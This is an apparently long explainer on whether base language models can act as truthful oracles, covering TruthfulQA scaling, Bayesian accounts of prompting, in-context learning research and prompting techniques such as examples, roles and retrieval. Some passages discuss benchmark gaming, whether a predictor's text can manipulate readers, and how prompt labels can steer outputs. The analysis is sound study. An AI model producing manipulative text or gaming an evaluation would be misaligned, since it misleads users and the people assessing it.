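The most natural reading of these results is that the models were imitating human error. Lin and colleagues had filtered many of the questions against the largest GPT-3, which could have made the test unfair to it, but they offered several pieces of evidence against that explanation. GPT-Neo/J, a separate model family that played no part in the filtering, showed a similar decline. Rewording the questions made little difference. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into plain trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. On the unfiltered questions alone, GPT-3's average truth score still fell from 0.38 for the smallest model to 0.28 for the largest. The lowest score, 0.26, belonged to the model with 6.7 billion parameters, so the decline with size was less regular than the headline result suggested.

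It also didn't last. An appendix to the same paper reports that newer models with filtered training data, a web browser or some kind of post-training did better, and that among the largest of them scores rose with size again. The rise was slow: a straight-line projection put InstructGPT at only 48% on the multiple-choice test even with 10²⁰ parameters. Progress was faster than that, as Lin and colleagues had expected. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, published by the benchmark's creators in January 2025, reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level on a new version with two choices per question. Even small models have improved a lot on the original task of writing an answer. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives scores for true and informative answers of 61.1% for an 8-billion-parameter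 Llama 3 and 76.1% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, both post-trained. A language model graded the answers, so the comparison with GPT-3's 18% is rough.

Some of the multiple-choice scores should be given less weight. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the old multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators responded with a two-choice version, but *judging by the cover* reports that six surface features, including word count and whether an answer opens with a negation, still help distinguish its true answers from its false ones.

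Post-trained models are weak evidence about janus's argument, which concerns base models. The creators' 2025 report gives mixed evidence on base models. They also seem to improve with size now, so the old trend no longer holds, but they remain well below chat models of the same general ability.

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared 63 base models from 16 families and found both trends. Among smaller models, TruthfulQA scores usually fell as scores on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, rose, while among larger models the two rose together. The trend reversed at sizes ranging from about 0.1 billion parameters in one family to 7 billion in another, and the estimate for one well-studied family was uncertain, between 2.9 and 13.4 billion. Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained on selected and machine-written text, showed no decline at any size. This is roughly what we would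 expect from the log-loss example, since removing myths from the training documents also removes the reward for repeating them. But Phi differs from the other families in more than its data, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

### What low loss leaves open

Some people who agreed with much of the essay *Simulators* still criticized it. *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* accepts that these models don't fit properly into the categories of oracle, genie, tool and agent, but recommends "predictor" as a plainer word than "simulator".

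One of its objections is that "simulation" suggests a single run of a single world. Given a news item that began with the politician John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub, an OpenAI model assigned a probability of about 90% to the text coming from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. Its next-token probabilities presumably averaged over many possible authors and dates. On this account, what looks like one character speaking is a blend of guesses about who might be speaking. janus had acknowledged that a prompt leaves most of the situation behind the text undetermined, so this is mainly a dispute about wording.

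The other objection is more serious because it concerns the step from good prediction to realistic text. If a language model's vocabulary included a token that never occurs in any document, and the model gave that token a probability of 1% at every position, its loss on real text would rise by only about 0.01 nats per token. But if the model wrote 1,000 tokens of its own, the token would have a 99.996% chance of appearing at least once. The model could write anything after that without affecting its training loss, because no training document contains the token.

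As far as anyone knows, real models don't have this exact defect, but the example shows that low loss on other people's text only loosely limits what an imperfect model does with its own. The critique tentatively mentions that base models often fall into repetitive loops that human writers would avoid. For an oracle, the gap between how a model handles other people's text and its own would matter most in long answers, where each sentence builds on text the model wrote itself.

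According to the critique, reasoning from first principles is also unlikely to reveal much about behaviour that the loss leaves open, and practical models based on experiments are likely to reveal more. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this view in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. They tested copies of two open model families, OLMo 3 and Apertus, saved at many points during pre-training. In one test, the prompt listed obvious claims labelled "true" or "false", and the model then had to label surprising ones, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that has learned to label claims by whether they sound true will get these wrong. Accuracy jumped up and down from one saved copy to another instead of climbing steadily during training.

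The sharpest jump came in a test of simple sums, where the answers to the worked examples ran 1, 2, 3. The next answer was not 4, so a model that continued the pattern instead of doing the sum would get it wrong. The largest OLMo 3 model got 81% right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its training loss was stable throughout. Wen and colleagues suspect that general and superficial methods compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determine which prevails.

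Two copies of a model can have almost the same loss but differ in whether they respond to what is true or to what sounds true. This supports janus's negative claim, since log loss evidently does not select for truth. It weakens the positive claim, because "simulator" describes what perfect training would produce, and finding out what a particular network does still requires testing it.

Another reply accepts that a base model is trained to predict text rather than to answer questions, but disputes how much this matters. Documents are full of facts, sums and reasoning, so a model that predicts them well must have learned a good deal about the world. Predicting a document sometimes requires more knowledge than writing it. For example, if a page shows a scrambled code followed by the original message, the writer only had to scramble the message by a fixed rule, but the predictor has to recover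 the message from the code, which can be practically impossible. On this view, a base model already has the ability to answer questions and lacks only the aim of doing so.

janus agreed that GPT-3 stored a vast amount of knowledge and that a suitable prompt could make it act as an oracle. The plain trivia questions in TruthfulQA also support the reply, since larger models knew more of the answers. The prompt that raised the largest GPT-3 from 20% to 58% true answers looks like further support, but it raised the share of true and informative answers only from 18% to 21%. It mostly made the model more evasive.

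The gap between base and chat models is better evidence. If two models do equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, but the post-trained one is much more truthful, the difference probably comes from what the training rewarded rather than what the models had learned. Amin also reports correcting 60% of faulty outputs in smaller models by adding one fixed pattern to their internal activity, without retraining. That would be hard to do if the models lacked the relevant information.

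But knowledge alone doesn't make an oracle. Although a well-informed novelist can answer many questions, a reader who mistakes the novel for a reference book will be misled.

### A base model against the four tests

The requirement that an oracle act only by answering questions is meant to restrict how it can act. A base model connected only to a screen meets that restriction because it can act only by producing text, although much of that text doesn't answer any question.

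A pretrained model is not trained to be truthful, since its training would have been the same if the myths in its documents had been facts. It is also not trained to inform the person asking. It may respond to a question with five more questions, and that counts as success if questions in its documents are followed by more questions.

A pretrained model largely meets the requirement that an oracle not choose answers for their effects. Pretraining scores each prediction against text that already exists, so no prediction can score better by changing what a reader does. The model's output may still be manipulative. For example, if the prompt begins a salesman's pitch, the likely continuation is persuasive and may persuade a reader. The model produces those words because salesmen write them, but the training loss alone cannot guarantee that an imperfect model has no other tendencies in the text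 it generates.

A base model does count as an oracle for the question "what comes next in this document?" It passes all four tests because it only returns probabilities, and its training rewards them for being accurate and informative, not for their effect on the reader. To get a true answer about anything else, the user has to supply the beginning of a document in which a true answer is likely to come next.

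## How a prompt changes what the model predicts

A prompt supplies the text that the model continues, without changing the model's parameters. Even so, placing a few solved problems before a question can turn a poor answer into a good one. A common explanation is that the prompt is evidence about what kind of source the document came from. The text so far makes some sources more likely than others, and the model gives more probability to what those sources would write next.

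### Weighing possible sources

Sampling from a base model at temperature 1 narrows its distribution over texts to those that begin with the prompt, which statisticians call conditioning. This holds for every such model, however bad its predictions are. The explanation above adds a hypothesis, namely that the distribution behaves like a mixture of different sources:

P(y | x) = sum over z of P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

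Here x is the prompt, y is a continuation, and z is a kind of source that could have written the prompt. P(z | x) is the probability of that source given the prompt, and P(y | x, z) is the probability that that source would continue the prompt with y.

Suppose, as an invented example, that only two kinds of source answer a certain type of question. Careful sources give true answers 95% of the time, and careless ones 30%. If the prompt contains only the question, the model assigns them weights of 0.3 and 0.7, so the chance of a true answer is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.495.

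Now the user puts another question of the same type, with its correct answer, at the start of the prompt. The careful source is about 3.2 times (0.95/0.30) as likely as the careless one to have written that answer, so Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence, multiplies the odds in favour of the careful source by 3.2. Each further correct example multiplies the odds by 3.2 again.

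| Correct examples in the prompt | Weight of the careful source | Chance of a true answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.495 |
| 1 | 0.576 | 0.674 |
| 2 | 0.811 | 0.827 |
| 3 | 0.932 | 0.906 |

Mistakes count for more than correct answers in this example because the careful source so rarely makes them. One wrong answer divides the odds by 14, and adding it to the three correct ones lowers the chance of a true answer to 0.62. The order of the examples doesn't matter because the calculation only multiplies the odds.

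Adding more examples cannot raise the chance of a correct answer above 0.95, because that is how often the careful source is right. In this picture, a prompt selects among the sources the model has learned and cannot improve on the best of them. But the best source may differ from one question to the next. A question about kidneys can give more weight to doctors, and a question about bridges can give more weight to engineers, so a model may answer a wider range of questions well than any single writer could.

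The ceiling also applies only to answers drawn at random from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding could remove the careful source's errors if they are occasional slips, but would repeat them every time if the source is reliably wrong about one question in twenty.

### Observations and facts

The text in a training set depends on much more than who wrote it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) starts from an imaginary system that predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief steals a diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, the picture may look the same as if the diamond were still in the vault, so a correct prediction of the picture isn't enough to establish whether the diamond is still there.

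For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process that turns the world into training data. People write things, websites publish them, and the developer's software collects the pages, filters them and splits them into tokens. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a capable predictor needs some model of the world behind this process, because what people write depends on their surroundings. On this account, the model infers which hidden circumstances would most likely have produced the prompt and predicts what else the camera would record in them.

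A prompt's effect on the prediction depends on the information the model already has. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a prompt in which Evan Hubinger moves away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family, while one with data showing that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that he left because of an earthquake.

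A prompt can therefore supply only what Hubinger and colleagues call an observation conditional. If a user writes "this is a verified answer", the model conditions on a document containing those words, not on anyone having verified the answer. The effect of the phrase depends on who tends to write it. In the two-source example, suppose that careless sources, which include advertisers, put it before 20% of their answers and careful sources put it before 5%. Adding the phrase to the bare question lowers the chance of a true answer from 0.495 to 0.36.

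A correctly solved example in a prompt is better evidence of a careful source than a claim of expertise, because careless sources are less likely to produce one. The example works even if the user wrote it, because the model's prediction uses only the words in the prompt as evidence. This is also why prompting can help at all, and why false labels can work.

Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that there was no single solution. When they presented the title as that of a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, the model wrote an introduction announcing a full solution. The new wording made it more likely that the document would claim to solve the problem. Readers cannot tell from the output whether the text was also the model's best attempt at a solution. These were single outputs from a post-trained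 model, so they illustrate the idea but do not test it.

Developers could narrow the possibilities by training on text labelled with its date and web address, so that a prompt could specify a reliable site. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that the label is one more observation, and someone could have faked it.

### Learning a task from examples

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey of explanations for this ability, credits the first Bayesian explanation to Xie, Liang and colleagues' *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021).

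"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" gives the example of a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". GPT-3's most probable next word is "Polish". In the paper's theory, each training document has a hidden concept that governs how one word leads to the next. Short biographies, for example, typically go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far, and it can apply the same inference to a prompt.

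The prompt jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which a biography would hardly ever do. These jumps make the concept harder to infer, but Xie and colleagues proved that a perfect predictor still approaches the best possible answers as the number of examples grows, as long as each example supplies more evidence about the concept than the jumps obscure. The weight of every rival concept relative to the right one then shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, as in the table above.

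The proof assumes that the right concept is one of those behind the training documents, and that a simple random process called a hidden Markov model generated each document. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) stresses that the proof does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial text of this kind. The networks learned from examples in the prompt and did better with more or longer examples. This ability depended on the hidden concepts in the data. The theory did not explain why larger networks learned better from examples than smaller ones with the same training loss, or why the order of the examples affected the answers.

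Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that wrong examples in a prompt do surprisingly little harm, given that they should mislead a model that treats examples as evidence about how a source answers. They tested six language models, each used in two ways, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. The prompts normally contained 16 examples, such as a film review followed by the label "positive". Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by no more than about 5 percentage points for nearly all the models. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. In the models they studied further, even examples with only wrong labels gave better results than no examples.

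Other changes mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with sentences from an unrelated collection, scores fell by 3 to 16 points for most of the models they tested. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the text. The examples apparently mainly showed what kind of text was coming and which answers were possible.

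This is a problem for the two-source example but not necessarily for the mixture formula. The hidden variable z may stand for a type of task instead of a writer's reliability, and a list of reviews labelled "positive" and "negative" indicates the same type of task even if the labels are wrong. The theory of Xie and colleagues allows for this because both the texts and the labels provide evidence about the concept.

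Later studies found that labels matter more than earlier work had suggested. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reports that models were sensitive to wrong labels in some experimental settings. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) measured the probabilities that models gave to the right labels as well as how often the top choice was right. They also varied the number of examples from zero to as many as would fit. With random labels, the largest Llama 2 model gave lower probabilities to the right answers on all nine tasks.

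Kossen and colleagues suggest several reasons why the earlier study missed this. A model's probabilities can change a lot before its top choice does. The harm from random labels grows with the number of examples, and the earlier study used only 16. Larger models react more strongly, and only one of the models that Min and colleagues tested had more than 20 billion parameters. On some tasks the models may also have been close to guessing, so wrong labels could not lower their accuracy much.

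Kossen and colleagues then tested whether models can learn something that was certainly not in their training data. They collected private messages between two of the paper's authors and had models identify who wrote each one. All but one did better than chance. This counts against a strict version of the selection picture, in which the model picks from a fixed list of known sources. A defender could reply that the model had learned a general type of document in which messages are sorted by writer, and inferred the details from the examples. That reply seems reasonable, but it makes the limits of prompting much harder to identify, because if z can include almost any rule that examples might follow, the formula rules out very little.

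Labels that contradict their ordinary meaning are a harder test. Suppose every positive review in the prompt is labelled "negative" and every negative one "positive". Few writers use the words this way, so the mixture picture predicts that the model will learn the swap slowly at first. But it also predicts that enough examples will lead the model to adopt the swapped labels, because repeated multiplication eventually overcomes any starting odds above zero. In the experiments by Kossen and colleagues, models partly learned the swapped labels, then levelled off and stayed less certain than with ordinary labels.

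*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that sufficiently large models override the ordinary meaning of labels, although the GPT-3 models dropped only to the level of guessing. Kossen and colleagues dispute the general claim, and a later test of a small model fits their account. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), Krishna Kumar gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 eight examples in each of eight classification tasks. Its average accuracy was 69.5% without examples, 79.3% with correct labels and 52.8% with systematically wrong ones. On short film reviews, the wrong labels lowered accuracy from 90.4% to 47.4%, whereas a model that had fully adopted the swapped meanings would have scored near zero.

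The Llama model in this test was post-trained, which may partly explain the result. According to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), training models to follow instructions weakened their ability to follow swapped labels. Further training on examples labeled with arbitrary symbols restored that ability.

### How closely models follow Bayes' rule

We can calculate exactly how much a prompt should change the answer when the prompt is a list of coin flips, but not when it is an ordinary question. If every possible bias of the coin is equally likely at first, then after n flips with h heads, the probability that the next flip is heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2). After eight heads in ten flips, it is 9/12, or 0.75.

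*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models broadly follow such updates when the prompt contains enough flips. Most of the error came from poor starting probabilities, not poor updating. The flips also outweighed statements in the prompt about the coin's bias. This fits the camera account, in which a statement about a coin shows only that someone wrote it.

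*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) reports less tidy results for seven post-trained models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, which received one flip at a time in a conversation. Their probabilities usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often moved them too little, and larger ones often moved them too close to 0 or 1.

Bayes' rule gives the same result for independent observations in any order, but Kossen and colleagues found that examples near the end of a prompt counted for more. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) describes a related requirement. Suppose a prompt lists the results of 50 patients in a drug trial. A researcher could ask for the probability that the next patient recovers, or could first have the model invent results for several more patients and add them to the prompt. The invented results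 contain no new information, so the two procedures should give the same probability on average. In simple artificial tasks, Falck and colleagues found that models passed this test with short runs of invented data, but their predictions drifted with longer ones. The paper reports violations in Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and concludes that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that models fail such exact tests, but measure how much more log loss they have than a perfect Bayesian predictor. After 256 observations with two possible outcomes, the extra loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 0.011 bits for a 14-billion-parameter one. These gaps are small, since the log loss for predicting a fair coin flip is one bit. The researchers calculated them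 after blending a 1% share of equal probabilities into the models' predictions. The predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies in the prompt, especially when there were few observations.

Both conclusions can be right, since a predictor can break an exact law and still give answers close to those the law gives. But the small gaps come from artificial data with a known rule, so they do not show how close a model comes on a medical question.

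Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, moved closer to ordinary prompts. They filled prompts with up to 128 exchanges in which a user asks whether the assistant would say a certain thing, and the assistant answers yes or no as, for example, a psychopath would. They then measured how probable the model made a matching answer to a new question. In the two-source example, every correct answer adds the same amount to the logarithm of the odds. Their formula lets the evidence grow more slowly:

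log odds = b + γN^(1 − α)

where N is the number of examples, b reflects the starting odds, and γ and α describe how quickly the evidence adds up. If α were 0.5, for instance, four examples would supply only twice as much evidence as one. The resulting curve is S-shaped, so the model's answers barely change at first, then change quickly, then level off. The correlation between the formula's predictions and the model's probabilities on data left out of the fitting was 0.98. Bigelow and colleagues could also predict how many examples it would take for the new persona to become more likely than the old one.

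This is the best evidence here that the picture can predict behaviour rather than just redescribe it, but it has limits. The researchers fitted the formula separately to each persona and to averages over many prompts. The rate at which evidence accumulates comes from the data, not from Bayes' rule. Slow growth might also look like levelling off over the number of examples that fit in a prompt, so it could explain part of what Kossen and colleagues saw with swapped labels.

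Samanta and colleagues tested the two sides of the mixture formula separately. They described four types of film viewer to each model, showed it 50 ratings by a new viewer, and asked which type the viewer was (z in the formula) and how the viewer would rate another film (y). The table gives the distance between each model's probabilities and the exact Bayesian ones, from 0 (a perfect match) to 100 (the greatest possible difference).

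| Model | Viewer's type | New rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 45.4 | 53.0 |

The larger model was better at identifying the viewer but worse at matching the exact probabilities for the new rating. If the models had been applying the formula, better weights for the viewer's type, z, should have improved their predictions of the rating, y. Some mismatch was inevitable because the exact calculation used more detailed information than the models received, but this does not explain why the larger model did better on one measure and worse on the other. A model's answer to a direct question about the viewer's type may not reflect whatever it uses to predict ratings. Stating the most likely type in the prompt improved the predicted ratings for some models, though not reliably.

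A similar problem can occur in conversations. *BED-LLM* (2025), which presents a method for gathering information through questions, reports that when earlier answers are left in the prompt, the model's beliefs often conflict with them. The text of the answers still affects the output, but the model often doesn't update on it correctly.

Instructions are harder to test because it is unclear how much evidence they supply. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes the effects of instructions without referring to hidden sources, as changes in how the model interprets a fixed input. For example, a prompt that stresses contradiction should lead the model to judge more pairs of sentences contradictory. This account predicts the direction of a change but not its size.

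### What happens inside the network

The experiments so far compare outputs with a formula, and a network could match the formula without calculating anything like the weight of a source. Some researchers argue instead that, while processing the prompt, networks carry out a learning procedure such as gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments used in training. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by examining the network's internal calculations.

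The simplest known mechanism is the induction head, a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and later "Albert Einstein was", an induction head makes "German" more likely to come next. This copying helps a model continue patterns and keep to a format. Copying alone cannot produce "Polish" after "Marie Curie was", because "Polish" appears nowhere in the prompt.

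A task vector is a better candidate for that role. It is a pattern of internal activity that forms as the model processes the examples, and it represents the task they have in common, such as naming a person's nationality. When researchers copy the pattern into a run without examples, the model often performs the task anyway. The task vector may correspond to the selected z, but it represents one task rather than a set of probabilities over many.

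Bigelow and colleagues computed the difference between the model's internal activity on two contrasting sets of prompts, then added multiples of that difference to the model's activity in later runs. Within a moderate range, this shifted the log odds of the persona by an amount proportional to the multiple, regardless of how many examples the prompt contained. Changing the starting odds in Bayes' rule would have the same effect. The intervention usually worked in only one or a few layers of the network, and it had no clear effect in some models, including a small Phi-4.

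Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for the probabilities themselves in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three new flights, then learns which one the user preferred. The user's preferences over price, duration, stops and departure time stay the same, so an ideal assistant can work them out gradually. The researchers compared three versions of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

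The version without special training agreed with the ideal assistant's recommendations about a third of the time, as expected by chance. A version trained on the users' true choices agreed 69% of the time, and one trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations, including its reasonable mistakes, agreed 84% of the time. The comparison favours this last version because it was trained on the standard used to score it.

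Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained simple readouts to recover the ideal assistant's probabilities from each model's internal activity. In both specially trained versions, the readouts could recover the probabilities before and after the latest evidence from the middle layers, more clearly in the version trained on the ideal recommendations. They found no sign of these probabilities in the untrained version. When the researchers inserted different probabilities into the version trained on ideal recommendations, its choices changed partly in line with them, so the probabilities had some influence on the output.

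A network can therefore store and use something like the weights in the mixture formula, but in this experiment it did so only after being trained to. For an ordinary prompt, the careful and careless sources are an analogy. It often predicts which way an example will move the answer, but it predicts the size of the change much less often.

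## Ways to build a prompt that yields the wanted answer

Most well-known prompting techniques date from 2020 to 2023, when users worked with base models or early assistants. Developers have since trained much of what these techniques supplied into the models, so several that once made a large difference now make little or none. The question "Who was the British prime minister when the *Titanic* sank?" can serve to compare the techniques. Finding the answer, H. H. Asquith, requires combining the date of the sinking with the dates of prime ministers' terms.

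### The bare question and the unfinished sentence

The simplest prompt is the question itself:

> Who was the British prime minister when the Titanic sank?

After this text, a base model gives some probability to an answer and some to further quiz questions or the start of an essay. A user can remove most of the alternatives by writing a document that stops just before the answer:

> When the Titanic sank, the British prime minister was

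A name is now by far the most likely continuation, and only the choice of name remains open. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) point out in *What's the Magic Word?* that many other tasks fit this fill-in-the-blank form, including logic puzzles and judging the mood of a sentence.

An unfinished sentence still doesn't specify how long the answer should be. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested it on LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage shows that only one word is missing, so a language model also gives probability to longer continuations. GPT-3 got 76.2% right. When the researchers marked the gap with a blank and put several completed passages first, it got 86.4%.

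Post-training has made models likely to follow a bare question with an answer, so users of current assistants rarely need to write an unfinished sentence for the model to complete. Programmers can still do this where the interface lets them write the start of the assistant's reply. On mathematics problems, this technique now tends to lower accuracy because the model has to answer without reasoning first.

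### Solved examples

A few-shot prompt shows the task already done:

> US president when the Wright brothers first flew: Theodore Roosevelt
>
> West German chancellor when the Berlin Wall fell: Helmut Kohl
>
> British prime minister when the Titanic sank:

The examples make a full name with nothing after it the likely continuation. GPT-3 became famous largely for how much it gained from them. These are its scores on three sets of general-knowledge questions, in per cent:

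| Test | Instruction only | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |

"Many" usually meant 10 to 100 examples. The best earlier model without access to documents, trained separately on each question set, scored 60.5%, 36.6% and 44.7%, so GPT-3 beat it only on TriviaQA. The examples answered different questions, so they can hardly have taught GPT-3 the facts it was missing on WebQuestions. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions or the style of the answers were unfamiliar to GPT-3. If so, the examples mainly showed it what an acceptable answer looked like.

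More recent experiments support this reading. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested post-trained models on mathematics problems with and without worked examples in the prompt. They noticed that models without examples often put their answer in a marked box, while popular scoring programs took the last number in the output as the answer. After they corrected the scoring, recent models mostly did at least as well without examples. Replacing half the text of the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference. Older models such as Llama 2, and very small ones, did gain from examples, apparently because they could not produce the intermediate steps on their own.

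*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with three models from 2024. The last column gives each model's best score with worked solutions from the dataset.

| Model | Problem alone | With "Let's think step by step" | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
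| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |

Mathstral, a model trained specifically for mathematical reasoning, scored almost ten points lower when its prompt included examples. Pushkin and colleagues attribute the drop to the model having to match someone else's style. Examples that the model had written itself lowered its score much less, which fits that explanation.

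Examples can also stop a model from writing out its reasoning. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, gave 29 open models five GSM8K problems with only the final answers, then a new problem. Without the examples, 43.7% of replies were longer than 16 tokens, often because they contained working. With the examples, 4.0% were, and average accuracy fell by 5.7 points. When the researchers prevented written reasoning in both conditions, the same examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points. The *Titanic* prompt above carries the same risk, since its examples give a name without any reasoning first.

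### Instructions, tips and threats

A user can also describe the task:

> Answer this question about British history. Give only the person's name, with no explanation. Who was the British prime minister when the Titanic sank?

A base model processes an instruction as one more line of a document, perhaps the heading of an exam paper, whereas a post-trained model will usually follow it. Instructions remain useful in current models because they specify what the asker wants, which training cannot supply in advance.

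However, models do not always comply with instructions. Ariel and colleagues told models to give only the final answer and not to show working "under any circumstances", but the models still answered a third of the GSM8K problems at length.

Popular advice also recommends promising the model a tip or threatening it. Wharton Generative AI Labs, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, tested this in its *Prompting Science* reports. The first report showed that small changes in wording can greatly change a model's results. A later one found that neither tips nor threats significantly improved results on difficult benchmarks, according to the summaries in the group's *Research and Insights*. Results on individual questions sometimes changed dramatically, but the researchers found no reliable way to predict which questions a given prompt would help, so a user can't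 know when to use a tip or threat.

### Assigned roles

Another common recommendation is to give the model a role:

> You are a world-class expert in British political history. Who was the British prime minister when the Titanic sank?

Giving a model an expert role is meant to make experts' answers more probable. In 2023, Zheng, Pei and colleagues, in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, found no gain from roles on 2,410 factual questions in four families of models. But AI companies' guides continued to recommend roles, and the fourth Wharton report, *Playing Pretend* by Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), tested the advice on harder questions.

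The researchers used 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry on which people with doctorates in the relevant field score about 65%. They added 300 questions in engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. They tested six models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, under twelve prompt conditions. One was a baseline, eight gave the model the role of a different kind of world-class expert, and three gave it a role with little knowledge: a layperson, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese. Each model answered each question 25 times per condition at temperature 1.

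On GPQA Diamond, no expert role reliably beat the baseline for any model. The only significant gain came from the young-child role, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 percentage points. One such gain is unsurprising among dozens of comparisons, and Basil and colleagues treat it as a quirk of that model. All three low-knowledge roles lowered o4-mini's accuracy, and the four-year-old role lowered GPT-4o's.

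On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models gained nothing significant from any expert role, and the researchers counted nine significant losses. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which all five expert roles in that comparison helped somewhat, with the engineer role adding 8.9 points. Matching the expert to the subject generally made no difference, but a mismatch could lead a model to decline questions. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was told it was an expert in an unrelated field, it declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of 25 attempts, usually citing a lack of expertise.

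Every condition, including the baseline, used a standard system prompt that called the model "a very intelligent assistant", so the experiment measured what an expert role adds to that description. The newest models tested date from the first half of 2025, and the result may not hold for their successors, though there is little reason to expect that more heavily trained models would need the role more. Lennart Meincke, who co-wrote the report, told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, that early users had expected a great deal from roles but that the choice of role now makes less difference.

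The two-source example from the previous section suggests why low-knowledge roles reduce accuracy more than expert roles improve it. If post-training has already raised the weight of the careful source to 0.97, the chance of a true answer is 0.931. A role that triples the careful source's odds raises that chance only to 0.943, while a role that divides those odds by three lowers it to 0.895. The loss is almost three times the gain because the chance was already close to the maximum its sources allow.

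In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks and found somewhat better results for expert roles, which usually helped or made no significant difference. The best results came from Llama 3.1 70B, which improved on 37% of the tasks and got worse on none when cast as an expert in each question's particular field. Very narrow expert roles made Gemma 2 27B worse on 22% of the tasks and better on half as many. Irrelevant details did more harm. Giving the model a name or a favourite colour lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case, though this measure takes the worst of the names or colours tried and so overstates the typical harm.

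Giving a model a role changes the style of its answers. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reports that, on 1,140 open-ended questions, expert roles added depth and reduced clarity. They worked best for requests for advice and for questions in medicine and psychology. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that expert roles raised ratings in five of eight categories of open-ended tasks but lowered accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. A role may make an answer about Asquith sound more like a historian's without making the name more likely to be right.

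### Supplied source text

Instead of relying on what the model learned in training, a user can put the relevant facts in the prompt:

> The Titanic sank on 15 April 1912. H. H. Asquith was prime minister from April 1908 to December 1916. Using this passage, say who was the British prime minister when the Titanic sank.

The right name is now in the text, where the model's copying mechanisms can copy it. When software finds the passage, engineers call the method retrieval-augmented generation. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) contrasts this method, which adds outside knowledge, with asking the model to reason using what it already has.

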